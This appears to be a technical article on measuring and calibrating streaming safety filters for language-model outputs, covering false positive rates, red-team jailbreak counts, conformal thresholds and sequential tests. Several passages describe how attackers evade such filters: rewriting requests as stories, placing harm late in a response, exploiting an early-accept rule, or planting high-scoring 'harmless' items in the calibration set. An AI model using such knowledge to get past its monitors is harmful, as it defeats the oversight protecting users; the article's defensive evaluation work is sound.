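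Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard detects 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flags 7.41% of harmless ones. Two of these sentences come to only about 20 tokens, because the software splits the text at commas as well as full stops and makes no exceptions for abbreviations or decimal numbers. Yu and colleagues count from the start of the response, so a flag in the first two sentences may come before any harmful content.

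Both percentages are averages over five test sets, and the results vary a good deal:

| Test set | Harmful, flagged within two sentences | Harmless, flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe (their own) | 89.8% | 4.8% |

The last false positive rate is derived from the published average. The best detection rate comes with by far the highest false positive rate. SentGuard can also output "uncertain", which Yu and colleagues mainly count as a flag in their streaming tests. This choice favours early detection over fewer false positives.

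The strongest evidence is the comparison on WildGuardTest. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless responses, close to SentGuard's 4.5%, but caught only 52.8% of harmful ones within two sentences, 36 points fewer than SentGuard. The half-point difference in false positives is far too small to explain that gap. SentGuard's mean delay was also much shorter, 2.6 sentences against 13.2. The mean counts only detected responses, but leaving out missed ones probably didn't make SentGuard look faster, because it caught more responses within six sentences than any other filter on all five test sets.

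On WildGuardTest, adding partial responses to the training data raised detection within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. This gain could reflect a lower threshold for flagging content. Yu and colleagues argue that it is more than a threshold shift because it persists at later sentences, but a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence. Ruling that out would require the false positive rates of both versions, and they report only detection rates and delays for this comparison.

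A false positive rate of 7.41% is very high for a deployed filter. If one in 1,000 responses were harmful, SentGuard would interrupt about 74 of the harmless ones. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since safety test sets contain many harmless responses about sensitive topics. It would have to fall by a factor of 74 to reach the 0.1% that Anthropic uses in its tests, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would also reduce early detection.

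### Why F1 and AUROC hide the strict end

F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless responses in the test set. Kavumba and colleagues' timing test contains only harmful responses, so no flag can be wrong and precision is always 100%. StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5 on this test therefore depends only on its recall, which is 95.1%.

If 1 in 1,000 responses were harmful, Li and colleagues' largest classifier for harmful responses would have an F1 of about 0.08 instead of 0.97.

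AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, but it gives every false positive rate from 0 to 100% equal weight, so the range below 1%, where a filter has to operate, makes up only a hundredth of the total. Suppose one classifier catches no harmful examples at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates, while a second catches 90% of them at rates up to 20% and all of them above that. The first has an AUROC of 0.99 and the second 0.98, although the first catches nothing at any threshold a developer would accept.

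A more direct measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator finds the threshold at which the filter flags, for example, 1% of harmless responses, and reports the share of harmful responses it catches at that threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall is 0% for the first classifier above and 90% for the second.

Recall at one rate can be noisy, because it depends on a few harmless responses with very high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* therefore uses log-space AUROC, which averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale:

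log-space AUROC = ½ × (area under recall, plotted against log₁₀ of the false positive rate, from −3 to −1)

The factor of ½ makes a perfect classifier score 1. The range from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so the two made-up classifiers score 0.5 and 0.9. On chemical weapons, the paper's best probe for Llama 3.1 has an ordinary AUROC of 98.7 out of 100, but a log-space AUROC of 81.7.

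Half of log-space AUROC still comes from false positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are too high for most products, and the metric ignores rates below 0.1%, where Anthropic's newest system operates. Measuring recall at low false positive rates also requires a lot of harmless text. With 895 harmless chats, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean flagging less than one chat.

### Harmless text that matches real traffic

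Like precision, all these measures depend on which harmless responses the evaluator collects. In the chemistry tests, the researchers compared the same harmful examples with several harmless sets. These are the log-space AUROCs of their best method:

| Harmless set | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Real chats on other subjects | 87.6 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
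| Real chats about chemistry | 68.0 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

This filter would most often interrupt people who ask a chatbot about chemistry, and only the last row includes them. A developer who tested only on exam questions would wrongly think the problem was solved.

Scores for the windowed attention probe from Kramár and colleagues varied even more when the researchers trained it on Llama 3.1. The probe scored 93.4 on a biology test whose harmless examples were ordinary chats, and 19.6 on one made up of conversations about biology.

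Test responses must also match real ones in length. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of harmless responses with 300 tokens and 1% of those with 3,000. If a fifth of real responses are long, the true rate is 0.28%, nearly three times the rate measured on short responses alone. A developer can sample test responses from real traffic, or measure the rate separately for each length and weight the results by how common each length is in real traffic.

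Recall varies between test sets as well. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model caught 95% of harmful examples in one dataset and 63% in another. They also measured how many harmful texts a classifier catches by the end of the harmful passage and at points up to 256 tokens later. Their classifier caught more than Qwen3Guard's streaming version at every point. But a lower threshold for flagging text could produce the same pattern, so the classifiers should be compared at the same false positive rate.

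### People who try again

Recall describes one attempt, and someone who wants dangerous information can make many. If the filter catches each attempt with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − *r*^*n*

This is the formula for false positives over repeated checks, with attempts in place of checks.

| Recall per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
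|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A filter with 95% recall looks strong in a benchmark table, but ten attempts have a 40% chance of defeating it at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the dependence can help either the attacker or the operator. If the filter always misses the same 5% of requests and always catches the rest, repeating a request achieves nothing, and the chance of getting through stays at 5%. But people also learn from each refusal and change their approach, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. *Segment-Level Coherence* acknowledges that its tests used a largely fixed set of attacks and that a person who adapts to the probe might do better. Repeated attempts can also alert the operator, because ten attempts at 95% recall produce 9.5 flags on average.

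A single miss may not be enough to do harm. If a dangerous project requires answers to eight questions, and the classifier misses each answer independently 5% of the time, the chance of getting all eight in one attempt each is about 4 in 100 billion. A single method that works on most questions is a greater danger, because the misses are then no longer independent. Anthropic calls such a method a universal jailbreak, and tests for it by paying people to find one.

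### How often red-teamers succeeded

These participants, known as red-teamers, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as thoroughly as a model without safeguards, as scored with a grading rubric. They divide the number of such attacks by the number of queries submitted.

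One vulnerability in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that the filter fails once in 198,000 harmful responses, because the queries include many hopeless attempts and an attack that succeeds can be used again.

The counts are also very small. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the number found gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate. The intervals below were calculated from the published counts:

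| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million. The production system has the lowest rate, but one more discovery would have doubled it to 10.1, above the rates of the two systems before it.

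A direct comparison is useful because systems with overlapping intervals can still differ in strength. The previous generation and the production system had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If their true rates were the same, the production system would have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the previous generation's, they would have done that well or better only about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are harder to defeat, but it doesn't show which of them is best.

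Cunningham and colleagues also report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system. They define this as an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found four against the previous generation. At that rate, we would expect an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 32% chance of finding none.

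These intervals understate the uncertainty. Participants build on their own earlier attempts, so their discoveries aren't independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payment scheme before testing the two-stage cascade. The result also depends on who searches for jailbreaks. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for that cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

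## Choosing a threshold from whole responses

To compare classifiers at the same false positive rate, or to deploy one at a chosen rate, a developer has to find the threshold that produces that rate. If developers treat each harmless response as a single observation, they can do this without modelling how step scores depend on one another.

The first step is to settle the complete filter, including the classifier, the schedule of checks and any smoothing. The filter then scores a calibration set of harmless responses that were not used in training, running through each one to the end without stopping it. Each response contributes only its highest smoothed score, and the threshold is a high quantile of these maxima. With 10,000 responses and a target of flagging 0.1% of them, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest maximum.

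### One number per response

Under the any-step rule, the response-level false positive rate is the share of harmless responses whose maximum score exceeds the threshold, so the developer can measure it directly. This works whether each maximum comes from 500 overlapping checks or 5,000 nearly independent ones. In the ten-block example, the Bonferroni correction gave a threshold of 4.61, but 3.72 would have been enough. With enough calibration responses, choosing the threshold from the maxima gives 3.72.

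Calibrating on whole responses also accounts for varying length if the calibration set has the same mix of lengths as real traffic. The set then contains short responses, which have few chances of a false positive, and long ones, which have many, in the right proportions. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that their version of the method works for runs of random length, whatever the dependence between steps.

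The method does assume that the calibration *responses* and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them all together. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but a set with 50 near-identical answers to one user doesn't, and it contains less information than its size suggests.

For other combining rules, the developer takes a different number from each response. For Delay-*k*, which flags a response after *k* high scores, this is the *k*th-highest score. For a rule that requires two flags in a row, the developer takes the lower score in each pair of consecutive scores and keeps the highest of these.

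Traffic that a live filter has already let through makes a bad calibration set. Suppose the current threshold flags 0.1% of harmless responses. The rest all have maximum scores below that threshold, so a new threshold that flags the top 0.1% of them would flag about 0.2% of all harmless responses. Each repetition would add roughly another 0.1 percentage points.

### Why accurate probabilities are not enough

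"Calibration" has a second meaning. A score is a calibrated probability if, for example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are harmful. Flagging only texts with a calibrated score of at least 0.99 does not necessarily keep the false positive rate below 1%, because the score gives the share of harmful texts among those with that score, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are flagged.

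Sadhuka and colleagues give an example using AI agents whose runs succeed or fail. Suppose a monitor accurately gives 99,000 runs a 99.5% probability of failure and another 1,000 runs a 50% probability. If all the runs were allowed to finish, 495 in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed. Stopping every run with a failure probability of at least 99% stops the whole first group. Only 0.5% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, but this is 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about 50%.

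Repeated checks add a second problem, because calibration at each check doesn't determine how many harmless responses a threshold flags overall. Suppose a filter checks each response ten times. At every check, 1% of responses score 0.5 and the rest score 0, and exactly half of those that score 0.5 are harmful. The scores are perfectly calibrated at each check. If the same harmless responses score 0.5 every time, a threshold of 0.4 flags about 0.5% of harmless responses. If different ones do so at each check, it flags about 5%. The two cases can be distinguished by each response's maximum score across the ten checks.

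Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated a monitor's scores with isotonic regression, a standard technique, but the false alarm rate still exceeded its limit. Better probabilities can help in other ways, because overconfident scores push the threshold to an extreme value, where chance differences between calibration sets matter more (*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, 2026). The guarantees below hold for any score, however badly calibrated.

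### Controlling the expected rate

The obvious way to meet a limit of 0.1% is to allow ten of the 10,000 calibration maxima above the threshold. This is slightly too lenient, because the developer has fitted the threshold to these particular responses. Conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), corrects for this. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

(number of calibration maxima above the threshold + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

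where *n* is the number of calibration responses and α is the limit. The extra 1 counts the next response as if the filter had flagged it. For *n* = 10,000 and α = 0.1%, the formula allows nine maxima above the threshold, so the threshold is the tenth-highest.

The reason is a matter of ranks. If the next harmless response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10,001. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/10,001, just under 0.1%. (Ties can only make the filter stricter about flagging.)

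This guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. A developer has only one, and its threshold may be too low by chance. With nine maxima above the threshold, the true false positive rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 0.1%. For 90% of calibration sets, the true rate is between 0.054% and 0.157%.

The false-positive rate varies much more when the calibration set is small. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) describes a filter for AI-generated video whose threshold was set on 112 harmless streams, with a 1% limit on false positives. On new harmless streams, 3.5% crossed the threshold, with a confidence interval from 1.4% to 8.7%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because with so few streams the threshold has to be the highest score any of them reached, and about a third of such calibration sets would leave the true rate above 1%. Users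 noticed nothing, because a crossing only triggered a second check that cleared the harmless streams.

### Controlling the rate with high confidence

A developer may instead want to be 95% sure that the true rate is within the limit. Algorithm 1 in the paper by Sadhuka and colleagues does this with the binomial distribution. It sorts the maxima from lowest to highest and finds the smallest position *k* for which

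P(Binomial(*n*, 1 − α) ≥ *k*) ≤ δ

where δ is the accepted risk of ending up above the limit, here 5%. The threshold is the *k*th-lowest maximum. It is easier to follow when counted from the top, where the algorithm allows the largest number *m* of maxima above the threshold for which

P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *m*) ≤ δ

If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, we would expect ten of 10,000 responses to score above the threshold. We would see four or fewer 2.9% of the time, and five or fewer 6.7% of the time. The algorithm therefore allows four, so the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum, the 9,996th from the bottom.

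*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses ranked scores in the same way and warns against simply setting the threshold where the measured error rate equals the limit. In the example, doing so would allow ten maxima above the threshold and leave a 58% chance that the true rate is over 0.1%.

The extra confidence has a price. With four maxima above the threshold, the true false positive rate averages 0.05%, half of what the developer was willing to accept. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent checks and a harmful passage that spans ten of them, halving the rate raises the threshold from 4.75 to 4.89 and lowers recall from 92% to 87%. A larger calibration set reduces this loss:

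| Calibration responses | Allowed above, expected rate | Allowed above, 95% confidence | Average true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | none possible | – |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 | 0.084% |

Conformal risk control makes sense when a developer recalibrates often, because rates that are slightly too high or too low average out over time. The high-confidence version suits a threshold that will stay in place for months.

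### The smallest usable calibration set

Both methods fail if the calibration set is too small for even the highest maximum to serve as a threshold. For conformal risk control, 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most α, so a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 harmless responses. For the high-confidence method, (1 − α)^*n* must be at most δ, which gives

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

or 2,995 responses for a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence. With fewer, Algorithm 1 sets the threshold to infinity, and the filter never flags anything.

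At these minimum sizes, a single unusual response determines the threshold. With 999 responses, the true rate has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%, three times the limit. A stricter limit needs proportionally more responses, so a limit of 0.01% requires 9,999 for the first method and 29,956 for the second.

Sadhuka and colleagues also use their algorithm to control the expected rate, assigning 90% of the limit to α and 10% to δ. With a total limit of 0.1%, this requires about 10,230 responses, ten times as many as conformal risk control requires for the same guarantee.

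### What the guarantees leave out

Neither guarantee covers recall. Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on two collections of harmful and harmless text, and false alarms stayed within the limits on both. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, with a classifier trained on that dataset. It stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The classifier there was Llama Guard, which separated harmful from harmless text less well.

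The same method can limit missed harm instead. Schirmer and colleagues take the highest score in each harmful response and choose a threshold that nearly all of these scores exceed. Nineteen harmful responses are enough to limit expected misses to 5%. The false positive rate then depends on the classifier, and on their maths problems it was high when they allowed few misses.

### How developers have chosen thresholds

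For their 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat
- a false positive rate of at most 5% on single-turn questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous

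The limits apply to the combined effect of the input and output classifiers, which is what users experience. On 5,000 real conversations, the chosen thresholds raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. An earlier prototype, with a design and thresholds that prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of real traffic.

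Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler criterion in 2026, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. This limits the flag rate rather than the false-positive rate, since it counts correct refusals too. The two rates are nearly the same when harmful requests are rare, and the developer doesn't have to label every conversation to measure the flag rate.

All three systems refused less than the target of 0.1% of queries in production, so WildChat was a cautious choice. The previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073%, the exchange classifier 0.038%, and the two-stage cascade 0.036%. For the cascade, the 0.1% applied to the second stage alone, and the first stage can only reduce the number of refusals. The first two systems had the same rate on WildChat but differed by a factor of almost two in production, so matching classifiers on a public dataset doesn't ensure that they are equally strict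 in use. For the cascade's first stage, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold by recall instead, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

Kramár and colleagues set no limit for their Gemini probes. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error,

(sum of weight × error rate) / (sum of weights)

with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Their reasoning is that ordinary users should almost never trigger the filter, while an occasional false positive on a security question is acceptable. According to their list of datasets, however, the validation data contained only ordinary prompts and attacks. The weight of 2 therefore had no effect on the threshold and only counted in the final test scores.

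### Thresholds from expected costs

A developer who can put a price on each kind of error can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per response:

cost = *c*ᶠ × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + *c*ᵐ × base rate × (1 − recall)

where *c*ᶠ is the cost of a false positive and *c*ᵐ the cost of a miss. Here are made-up results for three thresholds on a million responses, 100 of them harmful:

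| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.1% | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the errors at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are together as bad as about 10,500, 2,500 and 4,100 false positives, so 0.7 is best. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false positive, 0.9 is best, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.5 is best. The 0.7 threshold is best when a miss is between about 36 and 900 times as bad as a false positive.

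Someone has to choose that ratio, because measuring the classifier can't determine it. They must decide how many chemistry students the filter may interrupt to stop one person who wants to make a poison. The students are the ones interrupted, but other people could be poisoned if the filter misses a harmful response. A developer who sets a limit of 0.1% makes the same judgement without stating it. In this example, choosing 0.1% over the other two rates makes sense only if the ratio is between 36 and 900.

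The weights in the Gemini study also involve an unstated assumption about the base rate of attacks, because they apply to error rates rather than numbers of errors. The false positive rate counts ten times as much as the miss rate. This implies that one missed attack is about ten times as bad as one false positive if 1 in 100 prompts is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if 1 in 10,000 is. Two developers could therefore agree on the weights while disagreeing by a factor of 100 about how bad a missed attack is compared with a false positive.

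Conformal risk control doesn't extend easily to such costs. It requires an error that can only fall as the threshold rises. False positives meet this requirement, but the total cost falls at first and then rises as misses accumulate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for a fixed list of *m* candidate thresholds, in which the expected loss can exceed its target by on the order of √(log(*m*)/*n*). For 100 candidates and 10,000 responses, that is about 2 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% at stake. It is more practical to choose a false positive limit based on costs, then use a separate calibration set to find the threshold that meets it.

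### A comparison with a single check

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared methods on emails, which gives some evidence of how much a conformal threshold changes in practice. A classifier scores each email once, so there is no maximum over steps, but the threshold is chosen in the same way. They allowed false positives on 1% of legitimate emails and calibrated with 2,000 of them.

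With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test set, and the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%. The conformal threshold also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. Both thresholds use the same scores, so the conformal one only trades recall for fewer false positives, as any higher threshold would.

The two methods differed this much mainly because Claude returned only 11 distinct scores. Large groups of emails were tied, so a small change in the threshold could move a whole group across it. The conformal correction itself is tiny at this sample size, allowing 19 calibration emails above the threshold instead of the 20 that simple counting would allow. With a fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model that gave 1,176 distinct scores, the two methods flagged 0.8% and 0.6% of legitimate emails.

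Coarse scores can also make a valid threshold miss much of what it should catch. GPT-4o returned only ten distinct values, and none of the available thresholds gave a false-positive rate close to 1%, so the conformal method had to use one that flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of the unwanted ones. In a second test, Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly varying scores for each email, which gave 105 distinct values and a recall of 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives. A streaming guard that outputs only "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" has the same limitation, while a probe's scores are fine-grained enough to avoid it.

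### When traffic changes

All these calculations assume that future harmless responses resemble the calibration set. When they don't, Bista and colleagues give an upper limit of α + ε on the false positive rate, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). This limit is of little help when α is small. For example, if a new product feature makes up 1% of harmless traffic and the filter flags all of it, the rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

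A change in length alone can raise the rate. If users start asking for whole programs instead of short answers, a threshold set on the old mix of lengths will be too low. In the most extreme case, the Gemini probe's rate went from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on very long ones.

A change of subject matter has a similar effect. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false positive rate on different harmless text, and warns that curated prompts can differ greatly from real chats. Bista and colleagues tested this with two collections of legitimate email. When they calibrated BERT on one collection to flag at most 1% of emails, it flagged 2.1% of the other. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o flagged 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

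*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports a harder test, on a system that withholds a language model's answers when they are likely to be wrong. When a conformal threshold was set on one dataset and used on another, errors exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help in these cases, although it did when the data changed gradually. The result probably overstates the danger for a content filter, because the model's average error in these cases was already above the limit. A filter can always reduce its false positives by raising the threshold, though this lowers recall.

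Adjusting a threshold during use also requires someone to label responses. This work is manageable for false positives because only flagged responses need labels. Developers can also monitor the scores for changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares incoming scores with a stored reference. Its method raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams for the four classifiers tested. An alarm indicates that the scores have changed, but not where the new threshold should be.

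### Model updates

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so retraining that model can change the probe's scores for the same text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes whose thresholds gave a 5% false positive rate before an update. After the update, the probes still ranked texts in much the same order, but the false positive rate at the old threshold had drifted. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the drift. Updating a model that had already been through its later stages of training caused less drift than updating a base model.

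*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports worse results. It tested classifiers that read a model's numerical representations of text, and they failed abruptly once those representations had shifted by 1% to 2%. The paper recommends retraining the classifier with every model update. But it used artificial shifts, while the probe study used updated models. If the classifier's ranking of responses stays the same after an update, it may only need a new threshold.

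The probe study reset its thresholds with harmless inputs, choosing each new threshold to match the old one's decisions. This restored the intended rate only when the inputs came from the same population as the original validation data. For an output filter, rescoring the old responses isn't enough, because the updated model also writes differently. The developer has to generate new responses, run the complete filter on them and record the new maxima. This is necessary even for a separate guard model whose weights haven't changed, because it reads the updated model's text.

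### Adversaries

People who disguise harmful requests reduce recall but don't affect the false positive guarantee, which concerns only harmless responses. At the threshold that Kramár and colleagues chose, their selected probe missed 8.58% of ordinary short attacks, but 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A guarantee on missed harm offers little protection against such people, because it depends on future harmful responses resembling past ones, and attackers try to make theirs different.

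An attacker who can influence the calibration set can do more damage. With 10,000 responses and a limit of 0.1%, conformal risk control uses the tenth-highest maximum as the threshold. Ten planted responses with very high scores and a "harmless" label would raise the threshold to the lowest of their scores, and the filter would then miss most real harm. Against the high-confidence method, five would be enough. Accidental labelling mistakes have the same effect. If 1 in 1,000 responses in ordinary traffic is harmful and nobody removes them, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten. Developers should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration responses before they trust the threshold, and remove only the harmful ones. Removing harmless responses because they look unusual would make the threshold too low.

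### Separate thresholds

A single threshold can flag at most 0.1% of harmless responses overall but 2% of those about chemistry. A developer can set a separate threshold for chemistry, but this requires a separate calibration set of at least 999 harmless chemistry responses, or 2,995 for 95% confidence. If 1% of traffic is about chemistry, collecting 2,995 takes a random sample of about 300,000 responses.

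Equal false positive rates across subjects may not be the right goal either. Bringing the rate for chemistry down to 0.1% means raising the threshold for the subject in which harmful answers are most likely, so recall there will fall. It also gives attackers a reason to make their requests look like chemistry homework.

A filter with a separate threshold for each type of harm, such as PGuard with its 29 kinds of risk, applies every threshold to each response, so the total limit on false alarms has to cover all of them together. Dividing a limit of 0.1% equally among the 29 leaves about 0.0034% for each, which requires at least 28,999 harmless responses, though the same responses can serve for all 29. Like the Bonferroni correction, this division is too strict if the same responses tend to trigger several categories. A developer can avoid dividing the limit by putting the 29 scores on a common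 scale, taking the highest across all categories and steps, and calibrating a single threshold on that maximum.

Thresholds that depend on length are harder to use than they seem, since the filter knows only how much the model has written so far. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* suggests a separate threshold for each step as future work. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a way to do this for robots, with a band that follows the typical course of the scores in successful runs. In simplified form,

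threshold at step *t* = *m*ₜ + *c* × *d*ₜ

where *m*ₜ is the average score at step *t* in harmless responses and *d*ₜ is the spread of the scores around it. To set *c*, the developer computes (*s*ₜ − *m*ₜ)/*d*ₜ at every step of each calibration response, records the highest value, and takes a high quantile of these maxima as before. The averages and spreads should come from a separate set of responses, so that the calibration responses remain comparable to future ones.

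Such a band helps if scores on harmless text drift upwards as a response gets longer, because a constant threshold would then be too strict late in the response or too lenient early on. But estimating the band takes many long responses. If only 1% of 10,000 harmless responses reach token 5,000, the average and spread at that point are estimated from only 100 responses. A threshold that rises with length also gives attackers a reason to put the harmful part late in the response.

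## Sequential tests that stay valid at every step

A threshold set from whole responses works only if future responses have the same mix of lengths as the calibration set. Some sequential tests don't need this condition, because they keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit however many checks the filter makes. Most accumulate evidence as the response goes on instead of judging each score alone. But their guarantees depend on knowing how the scores behave on harmless text, and the simplest of these tests is slow to detect harm that follows a long harmless passage.

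### Spending an error budget

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit α equally, so the developer has to know the number of checks in advance. An error budget divides it unequally, for example like this:

limit for check *j* = 6α / (π² × *j*²)

The shares never add up to more than α, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. By the union bound, the response-level false positive rate stays below α for a response of any length, however the checks depend on one another.

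The drawback is that later checks need higher thresholds. With a limit of 0.1%, the first check is allowed a false alarm about once in 1,600 responses, the tenth once in 160,000, and the thousandth once in 1.6 billion. If scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 3.23 standard deviations at the first check to 4.37 at the tenth and 6.08 at the thousandth. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 checks uses a threshold of 4.75 at every check.

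A budget can also be split across restarts of a test instead of single checks. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses this series in a system that stops a language model once its answer seems complete. The system restarts its test when the text changes character, and each restart gets a smaller share of the budget. With a total limit of 10%, the evidence needed to stop rises from about 16 in the first segment to 411 in the fifth. The guarantee covers only stopping too early, not whether the answer is correct.

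With an error budget, each check is still a separate test. Ten scores just below the threshold don't trigger a flag, although together they may be strong evidence of harm.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to combine such evidence, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in factories. An inspector examines items one at a time and decides after each whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. The inspector tracks one number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good.

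For a filter, suppose the classifier flags 1% of the tokens in harmless text and 5% in harmful text, independently of one another. A flag here means only that one token's score crossed a threshold, and the response continues. A flagged token is five times as probable in harmful text, so it multiplies the evidence by 5. An unflagged token is slightly less probable in harmful text, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Starting from 1,

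evidence = 5^(flagged tokens) × 0.96^(unflagged tokens)

The filter stops the response when the evidence reaches 1,000. Four flags in a row bring it to 625 and five to 3,125. Five flags bring it past 1,000 even if there are up to 27 unflagged tokens among them.

The evidence can also fall, unlike the count in Delay-*k*, which keeps growing on long harmless responses. In the long run, the evidence grows only if the classifier flags more than about 2.5% of tokens. The test would therefore usually miss coded language in which the classifier flags 2% of tokens, even though that is twice the rate for harmless text.

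Wald's original test also has a lower limit. For a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, it rejects the batch when the ratio reaches about 900 and accepts it when the ratio falls to about 0.1. A filter can't use the lower limit safely. In the example, it would accept any response without a flag in its first 56 tokens and then stop checking, so an attacker could get harmful content through after a harmless opening. A streaming filter therefore uses only the upper limit and keeps checking until the response ends.

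### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The limit of 1,000 keeps the false positive rate at or below 1 in 1,000. On harmless text, the average factor by which one token multiplies the evidence is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the evidence has an expected value of 1 after any number of tokens.

Statisticians often explain this as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the text is harmful. If the text is harmless, the gambler's final sum averages at most one dollar, whatever rule they use to decide when to quit. Suppose they quit on reaching 1,000 dollars, or when the response ends. They can reach 1,000 dollars in at most 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, because otherwise those wins alone would bring the average above one dollar.

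An e-process is any running measure of evidence with this property. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define it as a sequence that starts a bet no one can expect to profit from. In symbols, the evidence *E* is never negative, and its expected value on harmless text is at most 1 at whatever moment someone chooses to stop. Ville's inequality then gives

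P(*E* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

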